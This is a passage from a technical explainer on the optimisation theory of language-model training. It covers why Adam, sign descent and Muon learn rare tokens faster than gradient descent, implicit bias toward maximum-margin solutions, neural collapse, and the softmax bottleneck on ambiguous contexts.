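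Rare words could be difficult for reasons other than their rarity, so the next experiment added rare classes to a balanced dataset. MNIST is a set of images of handwritten digits, with ten classes of about 5,000 training images each. Kunstner and colleagues copied some of the images, drew a small barcode in one corner, and treated every combination of digit and barcode as a new class. This added 10,240 classes with five images each, which made up about half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam improved on both halves. The barcodes themselves did not cause the difficulty, because on the barcoded images alone, where every class is equally rare, both optimisers reached a negligible error within 200 steps.

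The last experiment used no neural network. A linear softmax classifier had to match 22,528 random input vectors to 4,095 classes, whose frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law. The labels were unrelated to the inputs, so the classifier could only memorise them. Gradient descent again fell behind on the rare classes. This experiment and the one on MNIST used the full dataset at every step, which rules out the randomness of batches as the cause.

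If imbalance is the problem, giving rare classes more weight in the loss should help SGD. Weights proportional to 1/√fₖ helped consistently. Weights of 1/fₖ, which would cancel the imbalance completely, helped in some experiments and hurt in others, because they change the objective so much.

### How the cost grows with the vocabulary

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculate how many steps each method needs as the vocabulary grows. Their bigram model has one-hot contexts but uses the square loss instead of softmax and cross-entropy, because the softmax version has no closed-form solution for the course of training. The weights for each context approach the observed next-token frequencies, and their errors shrink by a factor of 1 − ηfₖ per step, as in the toy problem. Here fₖ is the frequency of the current token,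 not of the token to be predicted. Kunstner and Bach assume that these frequencies follow Zipf's law, and that the next-token frequencies after any given token also do when sorted by size.

At the start, each context contributes to the error in proportion to its frequency. With η = 1/f₁, the fraction of the error left after t steps is

r(t) = Σₖ (1/k) (1 − 1/k)^(2t) / Σₖ (1/k)

By then, training has practically finished for contexts ranked far above place 2t in the frequency list, and has hardly begun for those far below it. The finished ones cover about log(2t)/log V of the text, so r(t) is about 1 − log(2t)/log V. Setting this equal to a target ε and solving for t gives

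t ≈ ½ V^(1−ε)

For a small ε, the number of steps is almost proportional to the size of the vocabulary.

With sign descent the difficulty lies in the oscillations. Every context has V weights, and each of them keeps jumping around its target once it gets there, which Kunstner and Bach model as a constant error of η/2. To reach the largest target, f₁, within T steps, η has to be about f₁/T. The V oscillating weights then add about V f₁²/(4T²) to the squared error, so T must grow with √V to keep this sum constant. The full result is

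r ≈ 1/(1 + 1.64 τ²), with T = ½ τ √V

With V = 32,000, the formulas give about 5,700 steps of gradient descent and about 210 of sign descent to cut the error to 10 per cent, which makes sign descent about 27 times faster. The formulas hold in the limit of a very large vocabulary, and Kunstner and Bach warn that models can approach this limit slowly under Zipf's law. Adding up the series for r(t) directly gives about 3,750 steps for gradient descent, and the corresponding sum for sign descent gives about 200, which reduces the ratio to about 19. The choice of method hardly matters for a rough fit, since by the large-vocabulary formulas both methods halve the error in fewer than 100 steps.

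To check the theory on real text, Kunstner and Bach split OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, into tokens using four vocabularies of 1,000 to about 32,000 tokens. They counted all pairs of neighbouring tokens and computed the course of training from the counts. The error fell much as predicted, and the number of steps grew with the vocabulary at about the predicted rates, after they had fitted one constant per curve. This supports the assumption about frequencies, but the test still used a bigram model with square loss. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) extends the analysis to bigram models of limited capacity.

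### The same problem with softmax

Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, bring softmax back by simplifying the task instead. Their unigram model ignores the context and learns only how common each token is, so it has one logit per token. The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the true one, which is tiny for a rare token even when the prediction is several times too high. With a fixed step size, they prove, gradient descent needs a number of steps nearly proportional to V to reach a small error. After T steps of sign descent, the excess loss is at most

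(log V)² log T / (4T)

Sign descent does much better here than the √V of the square-loss model suggests. Under Zipf's law the correct logits span a range of log V, so no logit has to move further than about half of that, or 5.2 for V = 32,000. Oscillations also do less harm, because a small error in a logit changes its token's probability by the same small proportion, which is a tiny absolute change for a rare token.

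Yadav and colleagues arrived at this model by simplifying a one-layer transformer in stages. They trained it on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and compared SGD with sign descent on random batches. They then froze everything except the output layer, removed the attention layer, and gave all tokens the same vector. Sign descent clearly outperformed SGD at each stage, which is good evidence that neither attention nor depth is necessary for the gap. However, the proofs cover only sign descent, and Adam's advantage in this model still lacks a theoretical explanation.

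### When frequency does not decide

Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage, and one of their experiments shows that it is not enough by itself. When they drew the inputs of the linear model from a normal distribution with mean zero, gradient descent learned rare classes about as fast as common ones. In many dimensions, such vectors hardly overlap (they are nearly orthogonal), so each example acts as a separate context that occurs once, however common its class. With a mean of one, the inputs overlapped and gradient descent again learned rare classes more slowly. This second case is more realistic because the context vectors in transformers also overlap.

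The shape of the distribution also matters. If frequencies fall as 1/k² instead of 1/k, a handful of tokens make up nearly all of the text, and gradient descent can reduce most of the error without learning the rest. But sign descent still has V oscillating weights per context. The table gives the number of steps needed to cut the error to 10 per cent, calculated from Kunstner and Bach's formulas.

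| Vocabulary size | Gradient descent, 1/k | Sign descent, 1/k | Gradient descent, 1/k² | Sign descent, 1/k² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 37 | 15 | 46 |
| 32,000 | 5,700 | 210 | 15 | 260 |
| 256,000 | 37,000 | 590 | 15 | 730 |

Natural language is the worst case for gradient descent in this model because its token frequencies are very unequal and yet rare tokens still make up much of the text.

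The broadest challenge to the explanation comes from Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*. They trained a transformer on the human genome with a vocabulary of five tokens, four of which were about equally common and made up nearly all of the text. SGD still ended with a loss about 11 per cent higher than Adam's, so unequal token frequencies aren't necessary for the gap. Other kinds of imbalance could still cause it, since some longer patterns in the genome may be much more common than others. Kunstner and colleagues had already suggested that sentences and hidden rules in text could have the same effect as rare words.

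Zhang and colleagues also repeated an image experiment from the 2024 paper, in which a transformer had to learn classes with Zipf-like frequencies. With a more modern design and a cap on the size of the gradient, the gap between the optimisers shrank by 93 per cent. They changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. On ImageNet-21K, whose 19,167 classes also follow Zipf's law, an older image network called ResNet50 reached a 13 per cent lower loss with SGD than with Adam. After three changes to the network's layers, Adam had a 12 per cent advantage on the same images.

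Their results for text fit the rare-word explanation better. In a small GPT model, using Adam for the output layer and SGD for the rest closed 69 per cent of the gap. Also using Adam for the input embeddings and normalisation layers raised this to 88 per cent. Rare tokens should cause the most trouble in the output layer and the embeddings, because each token has its own weights there.

In nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Adam's performance improved relative to SGD's as the batches grew, with the total amount of training data held fixed. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) points out that rare tokens are just as rare in small-batch training, where SGD does well, so imbalance alone is not enough to produce a gap. One likely reason SGD does better with small batches is that it takes more steps on the same data, which gives it more time to learn the rare words.

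Small batches also harm sign descent directly in the unigram model. A token missing from a batch has a positive gradient, so its logit falls by a full η. When the token does appear, its logit rises by only the same amount. With V = 10,000 and batches of 64 tokens, the thousandth most common token appears in fewer than 1 per cent of batches, and sign descent lowers its logit in all the others. In Yadav and colleagues' simulations with the same vocabulary size, sign descent ended with a higher loss than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, and a lower one at 32,768. The formulas for full-batch training are therefore of little use for predicting how training with very small batches will go.

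*When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?* (2025) lists other possible causes from earlier research, including the curvature of the loss along the direction of each step and occasional very large errors in the gradient. Such errors cannot fully explain the gap, because it also appears when every step uses all the data. The evidence indicates that rare words are enough to cause the gap under common conditions, but the gap can also arise without them, and whether they cause it depends on the architecture and batch size.

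### Muon and rare facts

Muon, an optimiser from 2024, is now a serious rival to Adam. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) note in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* that recent state-of-the-art models with open weights were trained with it. Muon works on whole weight matrices instead of single weights. Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength, called its singular value. Muon averages recent gradients, sets all the non-zero singular values of the resulting matrix to 1, and uses the result to update the weights.

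In a linear softmax classifier with orthogonal context vectors, the strengths largely reflect how often each context occurs. Making them equal lets the classifier learn rare and common contexts at the same speed. Sign descent does the same if each context has its own coordinate, as with one-hot vectors. If the context vectors don't lie along the coordinate axes, each weight affects the predictions for many contexts, and the common contexts can determine the sign of its gradient.

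Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, prove this for Muon without its averaging, in a softmax model where each of K contexts has one right answer. Under gradient descent, the loss on item k falls as 1/(fₖt), the same rate as in the 2024 theorem. Under Muon, it falls roughly as K e^(−t) for every item. In a simulation with 100 items and some random labels, plain sign descent oscillated and failed to learn the rare items. An idealised version that first rotated the gradient into the right coordinates did as well as Muon with twice the step size, but those coordinates are not available to a real optimiser.

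The model also predicts that Muon should do better than Adam on rare items. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on transformers in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained a transformer with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared in the training data far more often than others. Both optimisers did well on the people who appeared often, but Muon learned the rare ones faster and more reliably. When they trained a transformer of the same size on ordinary web text, its validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam.

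In the question-answering experiment, the facts were rare rather than the words, which affects how far the linear model applies. In the standard version of Muon, Adam still trains the embeddings and the output layer, so Muon's gains must come from the matrices in between. Wang and colleagues traced most of these gains to the feed-forward layers and two of the four attention matrices, where earlier research had found that transformers store facts. They treat these matrices as linear memories that feed into a softmax, with fixed vectors for the questions and answers. In Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, the vectors for 3,000 different facts were close to orthogonal on average, which supports part of this account.

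## Which solution gradient descent picks among many

The optimiser affects how fast a model learns, and it can also affect which solution the model reaches. When a linear softmax classifier has enough weights, many weight matrices fit the training text equally well but can give different predictions for contexts that the text doesn't contain. Training still heads towards a particular one of these matrices, and researchers call this tendency implicit bias.

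For example, take a single context with the vector (1, 0). Its logits depend only on the first column of W, so the second column could hold any numbers without affecting the loss. The gradient for each row of W is a multiple of the context vector, so gradient descent never changes the second column. If that column starts at zero, it stays at zero, even though the loss has no term that penalizes large weights.

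### What it takes to reach the lowest loss

Thrampoulidis works out the implicit bias for next-token prediction with fixed context vectors. As in the one-hot model, the loss cannot fall below the entropy of the observed next-token frequencies. A context that always had the same next token adds nothing to this entropy, and a context with two equally frequent next tokens adds 0.69 times its share of the text. To bring the loss close to this entropy, the model must match the observed odds among the tokens seen after each context and push the probability of the unseen ones towards zero.

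Each requirement gives a condition on the data. The data are compatible if a single matrix U, with rows uₖ, produces the right odds everywhere. For every context j and any two tokens a and b seen after it,

(u_a − u_b) · hⱼ = log [q(a | j) / q(b | j)]

The data are separable if a single matrix M, with rows mₖ, lifts all the seen tokens of a context equally far above the unseen ones:

(m_a − m_b) · hⱼ = 0 for seen tokens a and b

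(m_a − m_v) · hⱼ ≥ 1 for a seen token a and an unseen token v

Now let W = U + γM. The term γM adds the same amount to the logits of all seen tokens, so their odds relative to one another depend only on U. Raising γ by 10 makes each unseen token at least 22,000 times less likely relative to the seen ones. The loss therefore approaches the entropy as γ grows.

Both conditions hold when the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, because W can then produce the required logits for every context. This leaves infinitely many choices of U and M.

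### Where gradient descent goes

W is a point in a space with V × d coordinates. Some directions in this space change the odds between two tokens that both follow the same context. Thrampoulidis proves that, under gradient descent, the part of W in the subspace spanned by these directions converges to a finite matrix, the only one there with the correct log-odds. The part perpendicular to the subspace grows without limit, and its direction approaches that of one particular M, the separating matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries. Equivalently, this M has the largest margin among separating matrices of the same length. The margin is the smallest logit gap between a seen and an unseen token in any context. The theorem holds for any starting point if the data meet both conditions and the step size is small enough.

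The margin matters because the loss depends exponentially on the logit gaps. If two matrices have length 100, and their margins per unit of length are 1 and 0.9, the excess loss is roughly e^(−100) for the first and e^(−90) for the second. The proof makes this comparison precise. Because the loss is convex, gradient descent must approach the floor, and it can do so only if the matrix keeps growing. If the matrix grew in any direction other than the best one, its loss would eventually be higher than that of a matrix of the same length in the best direction. Each unseen token also contributes to the gradient in proportion to its remaining probability, so late in training nearly all of the gradient comes from the tokens with the smallest gaps.

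The direction of W converges slowly, because the growing part increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps t, as in the one-hot model. The finite part does not grow, so the angle it creates between W and its limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t.

Thrampoulidis tested the theorem on 50 random contexts with 60-dimensional vectors, a vocabulary of 10 tokens and 6 possible next tokens per context. After 10,000 steps of gradient descent, the loss was near its lower bound and W was aligning with the predicted direction. Adam showed the same bias and reached this point faster.

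The result for Adam is a little surprising. Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given sum of squared changes, so it makes sense that it maximises the margin relative to the sum of squares. Sign descent, the simplified version of Adam, lowers the loss most for a given largest change in any one weight, which suggests that Adam should maximise the margin relative to the largest entry. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a proof that it does so in ordinary classification. Perhaps the directions that maximise the two margins were too close to tell apart on Thrampoulidis's random data.

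Muon measures size by the largest singular value. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how it trains a one-layer transformer in two phases. The first phase trains the output matrix on one-token contexts, each with a single next token. Muon reaches the best possible margin in one step, and later steps only widen the gaps. Because the contexts are orthogonal and equally frequent, gradient descent from zero would move in the same direction, so this phase doesn't distinguish the optimisers. The second phase freezes the output matrix and trains the attention weights. After t steps, the margin is within about (log t)/√t of the best possible, a much faster approach than 1/log t.

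### Three contexts, two dimensions, five words

Thrampoulidis illustrates the theorem with an example small enough to draw. It has three contexts, A, B and C, each represented by a two-dimensional vector, and a vocabulary of five words. Each context has three possible next words. Word 3 follows only A. The other words each follow two contexts, and words 1 and 5 follow the same two, B and C.

Each row of M is an arrow in the same plane as the context vectors. The arrow for word 3 points almost exactly along A, and the line perpendicular to it separates A from B and C. Every other word's arrow lies between the two contexts that the word follows. The arrow is longer when the angle between those contexts is wider, because it then points less directly at either one and the extra length compensates.

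If the context vectors have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, M can be worked out by hand. Let A be (1, 0), let word 2 follow A and B, and let word 4 follow A and C. The rows of M are then (−1.2, 0) for words 1 and 5, (0.8, 1.15) for word 2, (0.8, 0) for word 3 and (0.8, −1.15) for word 4. They give these logits, with the seen words in bold:

| Context | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
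|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.8** | −1.2 |
| B | **0.6** | **0.6** | −0.4 | −1.4 | **0.6** |
| C | **0.6** | −1.4 | −0.4 | **0.6** | **0.6** |

In each row the seen words tie. The smallest gap between seen and unseen words is 1, which occurs in contexts B and C. Word frequencies don't affect M, so words 1 and 5 have identical rows and differ only in the finite part, U. If word 1 follows B three times as often as word 5, their logits after B differ by log 3 ≈ 1.10. This difference stays the same while the gaps to the unseen words keep growing.

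The example has more contexts than dimensions, so having more dimensions than contexts is sufficient but not necessary. Matching the odds here means solving six equations, two per context, with eight adjustable numbers. (W has ten entries, but adding the same vector to every row changes no probability.) Liu gives another example in *Bigram 3* (2026). He generated bigram data for ten tokens from a table of logits with rank 3, and a model with trainable vectors reached the lowest loss with three dimensions but not with fewer. This bears only on the odds, because every token in his data could follow every other, so there were no impossible next tokens to separate from possible ones. Neither example shows how many real contexts a vector of a few thousand numbers can serve.

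### Letting the context vectors move

Zhao and colleagues make the context vectors trainable, so the vectors need only at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, rather than more dimensions than contexts. Because the loss is no longer convex, they study gradient descent indirectly. They add a small penalty on the squared size of all weights and context vectors, and study how the best solution changes as the penalty shrinks to zero. Thrampoulidis proved that with fixed context vectors, this leads to the same solution as gradient descent. With trainable ones, it is a plausible stand-in for gradient descent, which Zhao and colleagues checked by experiment.

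The logits form a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. Many choices of token vectors and context vectors give the same table, and the smallest penalty among them is the sum of the table's singular values. Training therefore favours tables made of a few strong patterns. As before, the logits split into a finite part that sets the odds and a growing part that depends only on which tokens each context allows.

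It follows that two contexts with the same possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if the tokens have very different frequencies. The model can still give each context its own probabilities, because the difference that encodes them becomes negligible relative to the length of the vectors. When the sets of possible next tokens only overlap, a rough rule for the similarity of two contexts is

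(number of next tokens they share) − (product of the two sets' sizes) / V

In the five-word example, this gives 2 − 9/5 = 0.2 for the pair B and C, and 1 − 9/5 = −0.8 for A paired with either B or C. In the exact limit, which requires a matrix square root, B and C are 89 degrees apart and A is 115 degrees from each.

In a transformer that Zhao and colleagues trained on simplified children's stories, the vector for the context "boy named Timmy. Timmy" ended up close to the vector for "kid called Lilly. She", which allows similar continuations. The vectors for verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" also ended up close together. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* finds that the main patterns in the table of seen and unseen tokens correspond to concepts. All this structure comes from next tokens that different contexts share.

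*Unigram toy model is surprisingly rich* (Liu, 2026) reports a related effect in an even simpler setting, where the next token doesn't depend on the context. One dimension is then enough, because every context vector can be the number 1 and every token's weight can be the log of its frequency. Liu gave the model 100 dimensions for 100 tokens and found that its vectors used far fewer, especially at high learning rates. The argument that one dimension is enough is sound, but the evidence that the trained vectors use few dimensions comes from plots in a single blog post. Liu calls the effect representation collapse. It differs from the similarly named neural collapse, where the vectors spread out over as many dimensions as possible.

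### If no context ever repeats

Long contexts are a problem for the theory because they almost never occur twice. Each has a single observed next token, so the entropy floor is zero, there are no odds to match, and only the growing part is left. By the rule above, two contexts have a similarity of 1 − 1/V if their next token is the same and −1/V if it isn't. All contexts that came before "vase" therefore get the same vector. If all next tokens are equally common, that vector is exactly as far from the one for contexts before "window" as from the one for contexts before "Tuesday".

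Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered this arrangement in image classifiers in 2020 and named it neural collapse. The class vectors form an equilateral triangle if there are three classes, a regular tetrahedron if there are four, and so on. Language models don't end up like this, since they learn that "Mary broke the" is followed by something breakable. In 2024, Thrampoulidis dismissed the case where every context has only one next token as unrealistic for language, but in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis treated it as the normal case for long contexts and asked where the meaningful structure comes from.

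They built three artificial languages in which hidden categories determine the next token but no context occurs twice. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs consists of a unique ID number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The correct next token is one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The loss doesn't depend on which labels share an attribute, so it relates "red circle" no more closely to "red square" than to "blue star". They trained transformers with one to eight layers for 10,000 passes over the data. During training, they compared the similarities between context vectors with the number of attributes the inputs share and with the pattern expected under neural collapse.

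Early in training, the correlation between vector similarity and shared attributes was close to 1 for some models, so the vectors for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue stars. This structure then faded, and the distances between labels became more equal. Larger models showed stronger structure early on and more equal distances later, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the early structure. Clustering of inputs with the same label can't explain it either, because the structure remained when the comparison excluded all pairs with the same label.

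The second language has 10,000 sentences in which the subject's class and the verb's class together determine the object. There are ten classes of each, and the verbs have Zipf-like frequencies. The structure again rose and fell, but the vectors did not become fully uniform. The third language has 2,000 strings with nested brackets, and a token's position in the tree determines whether it fixes the category of the next token. Here the structure peaked later, and models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept much of it to the end.

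A model without attention behaves the same way, and its first gradient step shows why. Its context vector is the sum of trainable vectors for the tokens in the context, scaled to length 1. A gradient step on one context changes the vectors of its tokens, which moves every other context that contains any of them. Suppose there are 100 contexts per label and one token for each colour and shape. In the first step, a red-circle context moves 1 unit towards its own label because of its ID, and 200 units because of the tokens "red" and "circle". Those two tokens also move it 100 units towards each of the four labels that share its colour or shape. Red circles and red squares therefore start moving in similar directions.

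The IDs have their effect later. Each belongs to a single context, so it can correct whatever the shared tokens get wrong. Because context vectors are scaled to length 1, the loss is lowest when each one points in exactly the same direction as its label vector. The paper proves that if gradient descent reaches the lowest loss, with the label vectors held fixed, the result is neural collapse. Without the scaling, the meaningful structure survives to the end. So in this model, unique contexts alone don't erase that structure, but transformers usually have a similar normalisation step before the last layer.

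This convincingly answers the claim that unique contexts leave nothing meaningful to learn, but it is weaker as an account of real language models. The artificial categories fully determine the answer, and these models trained on the same examples thousands of times, while language models train on most of their text once or a few times. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis leave open what happens with fresh data. They also point out that the first few tokens of real texts repeat with different continuations. These short contexts might give a model its first meaningful structure, or they might be too small a share of the text to matter.

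### How far real training is from the limit

Neural collapse normally requires at most d + 1 classes in d dimensions, equally common classes, no ambiguous examples, and training that continues well after the model gets every example right. Wu and Papyan (2024) observe in *Linguistic Collapse* that language models meet none of these conditions. The children's stories they used had 29,233 distinct tokens, while their models had at most 1,024 dimensions. A token occurred 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Over half of the sequences began with "Once upon a time", and a comma came next in only about three quarters of those.

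They trained 230 transformers with 3.4 to 205 million weights for between one and ten passes over this text. With larger models and longer training, contexts with the same next token clustered more tightly and the averages of these clusters spread out more evenly, both of which are properties of neural collapse. There were too many tokens for the averages to all be equally far apart. In full collapse, the rows of W also line up with the cluster averages, but larger models and longer training did not bring them closer to doing so. Models that were closer to collapse also predicted new text better, even when they differed only in their random seed, so a step toward collapse does not always mean a loss of meaning.

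If no context repeats, the lowest possible training loss is zero. Wang and colleagues' transformers still had losses above 3.5 on new web text, and a model that sees each text only once has about the same loss on its training text, so its training loss stays far above the minimum. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that current state-of-the-art models do not reach the regime their paper analyses. The limit is more relevant to small models that train on the same text many times, like those in their experiments.

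## Contexts that allow many next tokens

Nearly every text that begins "Once upon a" continues with "time", while dozens of words could follow "She opened the". Zucchet and colleagues argue that language models learn such open-ended predictions less accurately, even when the two kinds of context are equally common. They call this the curse of ambiguity.

The paper's model is a linear softmax classifier whose context vectors have length 1 and random directions. Each context has k possible next tokens, picked at random, each with probability 1/k. All other tokens have probability zero, so k alone determines how ambiguous a context is. Real next-token distributions are uneven, so the paper measures their ambiguity by the effective support size, the exponential of the entropy. It equals k when k tokens are equally likely. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is about 2.5,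 because the rare token counts for less.

### How many contexts the weights can store

Suppose the model has to learn n contexts, each with its own set of k possible next tokens. Zucchet and colleagues write down a weight matrix that does this. Let s(a | i) be 1 − k/V if token a can follow context i, and −k/V if it can't. The row of W for token a is then

w_a = β Σᵢ s(a | i) hᵢ

where β sets the overall scale. One step of gradient descent from zero weights gives the same matrix up to scale, so it is a crude solution but not an artificial one. In context j, token a gets the logit

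w_a · hⱼ = β [ s(a | j) + Σᵢ s(a | i) (hᵢ · hⱼ) ]

with the sum running over all contexts except j. The first term is the signal, and it is exactly 1 higher for possible tokens than for impossible ones. The sum is interference from everything else the matrix stores. It averages zero, but it varies from token to token. The dot product of two random unit vectors has variance 1/d, and s has variance of about k/V if k is much smaller than V. Each stored context therefore adds about k/(dV) to the variance, and n contexts add nk/(dV). The model can tell possible from impossible tokens while this is well below 1, so

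n ≲ dV/k

up to a logarithmic factor, which comes from requiring small interference for every token in every context at once. The last layer's storage capacity is proportional to its number of weights, dV, and inversely proportional to the number of possible next tokens, k.

No other weight matrix can do much better. The proof compares the number of ways to assign sets of k tokens to n contexts with the number of assignments that dV adjustable weights can produce. Once n is too large, the weights can produce almost none of the assignments.

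To test the formula, Zucchet and colleagues trained a linear classifier with d = V = 128, raised k from 1 to 32, and counted how many contexts it could store with the right k tokens ranked highest. The trained classifier stored 7 to 15 times as many contexts as the hand-made matrix. Its count fell as k to the power −0.77, compared with −0.97 for the hand-made matrix. A tenfold increase in k therefore reduces the number of contexts the trained classifier can store by a factor of about 6 rather than 10, though the researchers treat the two exponents as similar.

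The counting argument may explain this. The information needed to pick a set of k tokens out of V is the logarithm of the number of possible sets, which grows more slowly than k. For V = 128 and k from 1 to 32, it grows roughly as k to the power 0.77, which matches the measured growth. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, picking a set of ten takes about 8.5 times as much information as picking a single token, so the simple 1/k rule is nearly correct.

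### The softmax bottleneck

Storage depends on the total number of weights, but the dimension d sets a separate limit. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai et al., 2017) described this limit for an older type of language model. The true log-probabilities form a table with one row per context and one column per token. The model's logits form a table of the same size, and its rank is at most d because every row is a combination of the same d patterns. Taking the log of the softmax subtracts a constant from each row, which can raise the rank by 1. If the true table has a rank above d + 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context, however good the rest of the network is.

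Nobody knows the rank of the true table. Yang and colleagues argued that it is high because small changes in context change the predictions in many ways. The word "north", for example, often precedes "korea" in an article on world politics but rarely does in a textbook on American history. They averaged several softmax distributions, which removes the limit on the rank. Their model reached a perplexity of 54.4 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 57.3 for the best earlier model, and had slightly fewer weights. Part of the gain may have come from the mixture's extra flexibility rather than its rank. The mixture also takes a lot of computation, as Ganea, Gelly and colleagues point out in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019), and current models still use a single softmax.

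The rank argument rules out a perfect fit but does not give the size of the error. A theorem by Ganea and colleagues describes the best fit for one context when the token vectors are fixed. The best prediction has the same average token vector as the true distribution and the highest entropy of all distributions with that average. With d dimensions, the model can therefore match d averages, and it spreads the probability as widely as those averages allow. The entropy of the prediction is always at least as high as that of the true distribution.

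A small d does little harm to the predicted probabilities of the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the top token its correct probability in every context, whatever the vocabulary size. Basri and Jacobs extend this result to several top tokens in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (2026).

For k equally likely tokens, Zucchet and colleagues find the exact threshold. If the network can produce any context vector it likes, the classifier can represent every such distribution as closely as desired when d ≥ 2k, and not otherwise. (The theorem assumes a vocabulary of at least 2k + 2 tokens, and more tokens than dimensions.)

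A polynomial shows why 2k dimensions are enough. Give each token a a different number t_a, and let its row of W be (t_a, t_a², …, t_a^d). The logits are then the values of a polynomial of degree d, and the context vector supplies the coefficients. For a context with the possible tokens b and c, choose

−(t − t_b)² (t − t_c)²

which is zero at those two tokens and negative everywhere else. With six tokens numbered 1 to 6, of which 2 and 4 are possible, the logits are −9, 0, −1, 0, −9 and −64. (The constant term needs no dimension, because it shifts all logits equally.) Multiplying the logits by a large number pushes the probabilities of the other four tokens towards zero and leaves the two possible ones tied. Each possible token takes two powers of t, so k tokens take 2k dimensions.

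Fewer than 2k dimensions are not enough. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions include two separate groups such that a weighted average of one equals a weighted average of the other. Logits are linear in the token vectors, so the same weighted averages of the logits are also equal. If d is below 2k, the smaller group, A, has at most k tokens, so some context allows every token in A but not every token in the other group, B. In that context, all the tokens in A have the top logit and at least one token in B has a lower one, so the two averages differ, which is a contradiction.

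By this measure, 4,096 dimensions could handle up to 2,048 equally likely tokens, and few contexts need that many. But the polynomial solution is fragile. Even in the small example, token 3 is only 1 below the two winners while token 6 is 64 below, and with thousands of tokens a tiny error in the context vector would change the order. Zucchet and colleagues show that random token vectors tolerate such errors if d is larger by a factor proportional to log(V/k), although the tolerated error still shrinks as 1/√k. The theorem also covers only equally likely tokens, and matching arbitrary probabilities takes nearly as many dimensions as there are tokens.

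### What the last layer passes back

A small d may also make training less efficient. The error in a prediction is a list of V numbers, one per token, but the last layer passes only d numbers back to the rest of the network, the sum of the token vectors weighted by their errors. Godey and Artzi found that in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, the part of the error that the last layer cannot pass back had 95 to 99 per cent of the length of the full error.

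The part that gets through is larger than this suggests, because the two parts are at right angles and so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. It still has about 14 to 31 per cent of the full length, in line with the cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report.

They consider the loss harmful, but their experiment on eight models with 2 billion weights does not isolate its effect, because narrowing the last step also limits which predictions a model can make. Either or both effects could explain why the model with 4,096 dimensions in its last step needed only 700 million tokens to reach the loss value that the model with 32 dimensions had after 11 billion.

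Murugan did separate the two effects, in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026), using much smaller transformers. One set had 2.26 million weights, 8,192 tokens and 96 dimensions. Halving the rank of only the signal passed back raised the validation loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the layer itself raised it by 0.18. Most of the increase therefore came from the restricted predictions. Murugan also points out that the part of the error that isn't passed back still trains W. In an even smaller model, removing that part from the updates to W raised the loss by 0.63.

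Godey and Artzi's other evidence comes from an artificial language in which every text repeats a single random token. A transformer with 576 dimensions learned it easily with a small vocabulary but failed with 131,072 tokens, although each token appeared about 300 times. Murugan makes the strong objection that in this experiment the 300 appearances came from only about five texts per token, so a shortage of independent examples could explain the failure. The question is still open for large models, because Murugan's models were about a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's.

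### Slower learning

For a model far below its storage capacity, Zucchet and colleagues treat each context separately and follow gradient descent with very small steps. All logits start at zero, so by symmetry only the gap g between the logits of possible and impossible tokens matters. Let p₁ be the predicted probability of each possible token and p₀ that of each impossible one. The first group's logits rise at the rate 1/k − p₁ and the second group's fall at the rate p₀. Adding these and inserting the softmax formula gives

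dg/dt = 1/k − p₁ + p₀ = V / [k (V − k + k e^g)]

where t is the number of steps on this context times the step size. The KL divergence from the true distribution is

KL = log [1 + (V − k)/(k e^g)]

At the start e^g is 1, so the gap grows at the rate 1/k and

KL ≈ log(V/k) − t/k

An ambiguous context starts closer to the truth, because a model that treats all tokens as equally likely is less wrong about it. But it improves k times more slowly, since each possible token follows it only one time in k. Late in training the term k e^g dominates. Then e^g ≈ Vt/k², and

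KL ≈ k(V − k)/(tV) ≈ k/t

All contexts now improve at the same relative pace, with the ambiguous ones about k times further from the truth.

Much of this slowness comes from sampling rather than from neural networks. Estimating k equally likely probabilities by counting m samples also gives an error of order k/m. With ten equally likely tokens, it takes 29 samples on average to see every token at least once.

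The loss of real language models probably falls more slowly than the predicted 1/t. According to *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), softmax and cross-entropy can make the loss fall as t to the power −1/3 when the true distributions have low entropy, and language models follow that law during training. Halving the loss would then take eight times the training time, compared with twice the time under 1/t.

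### Noise from sampled tokens

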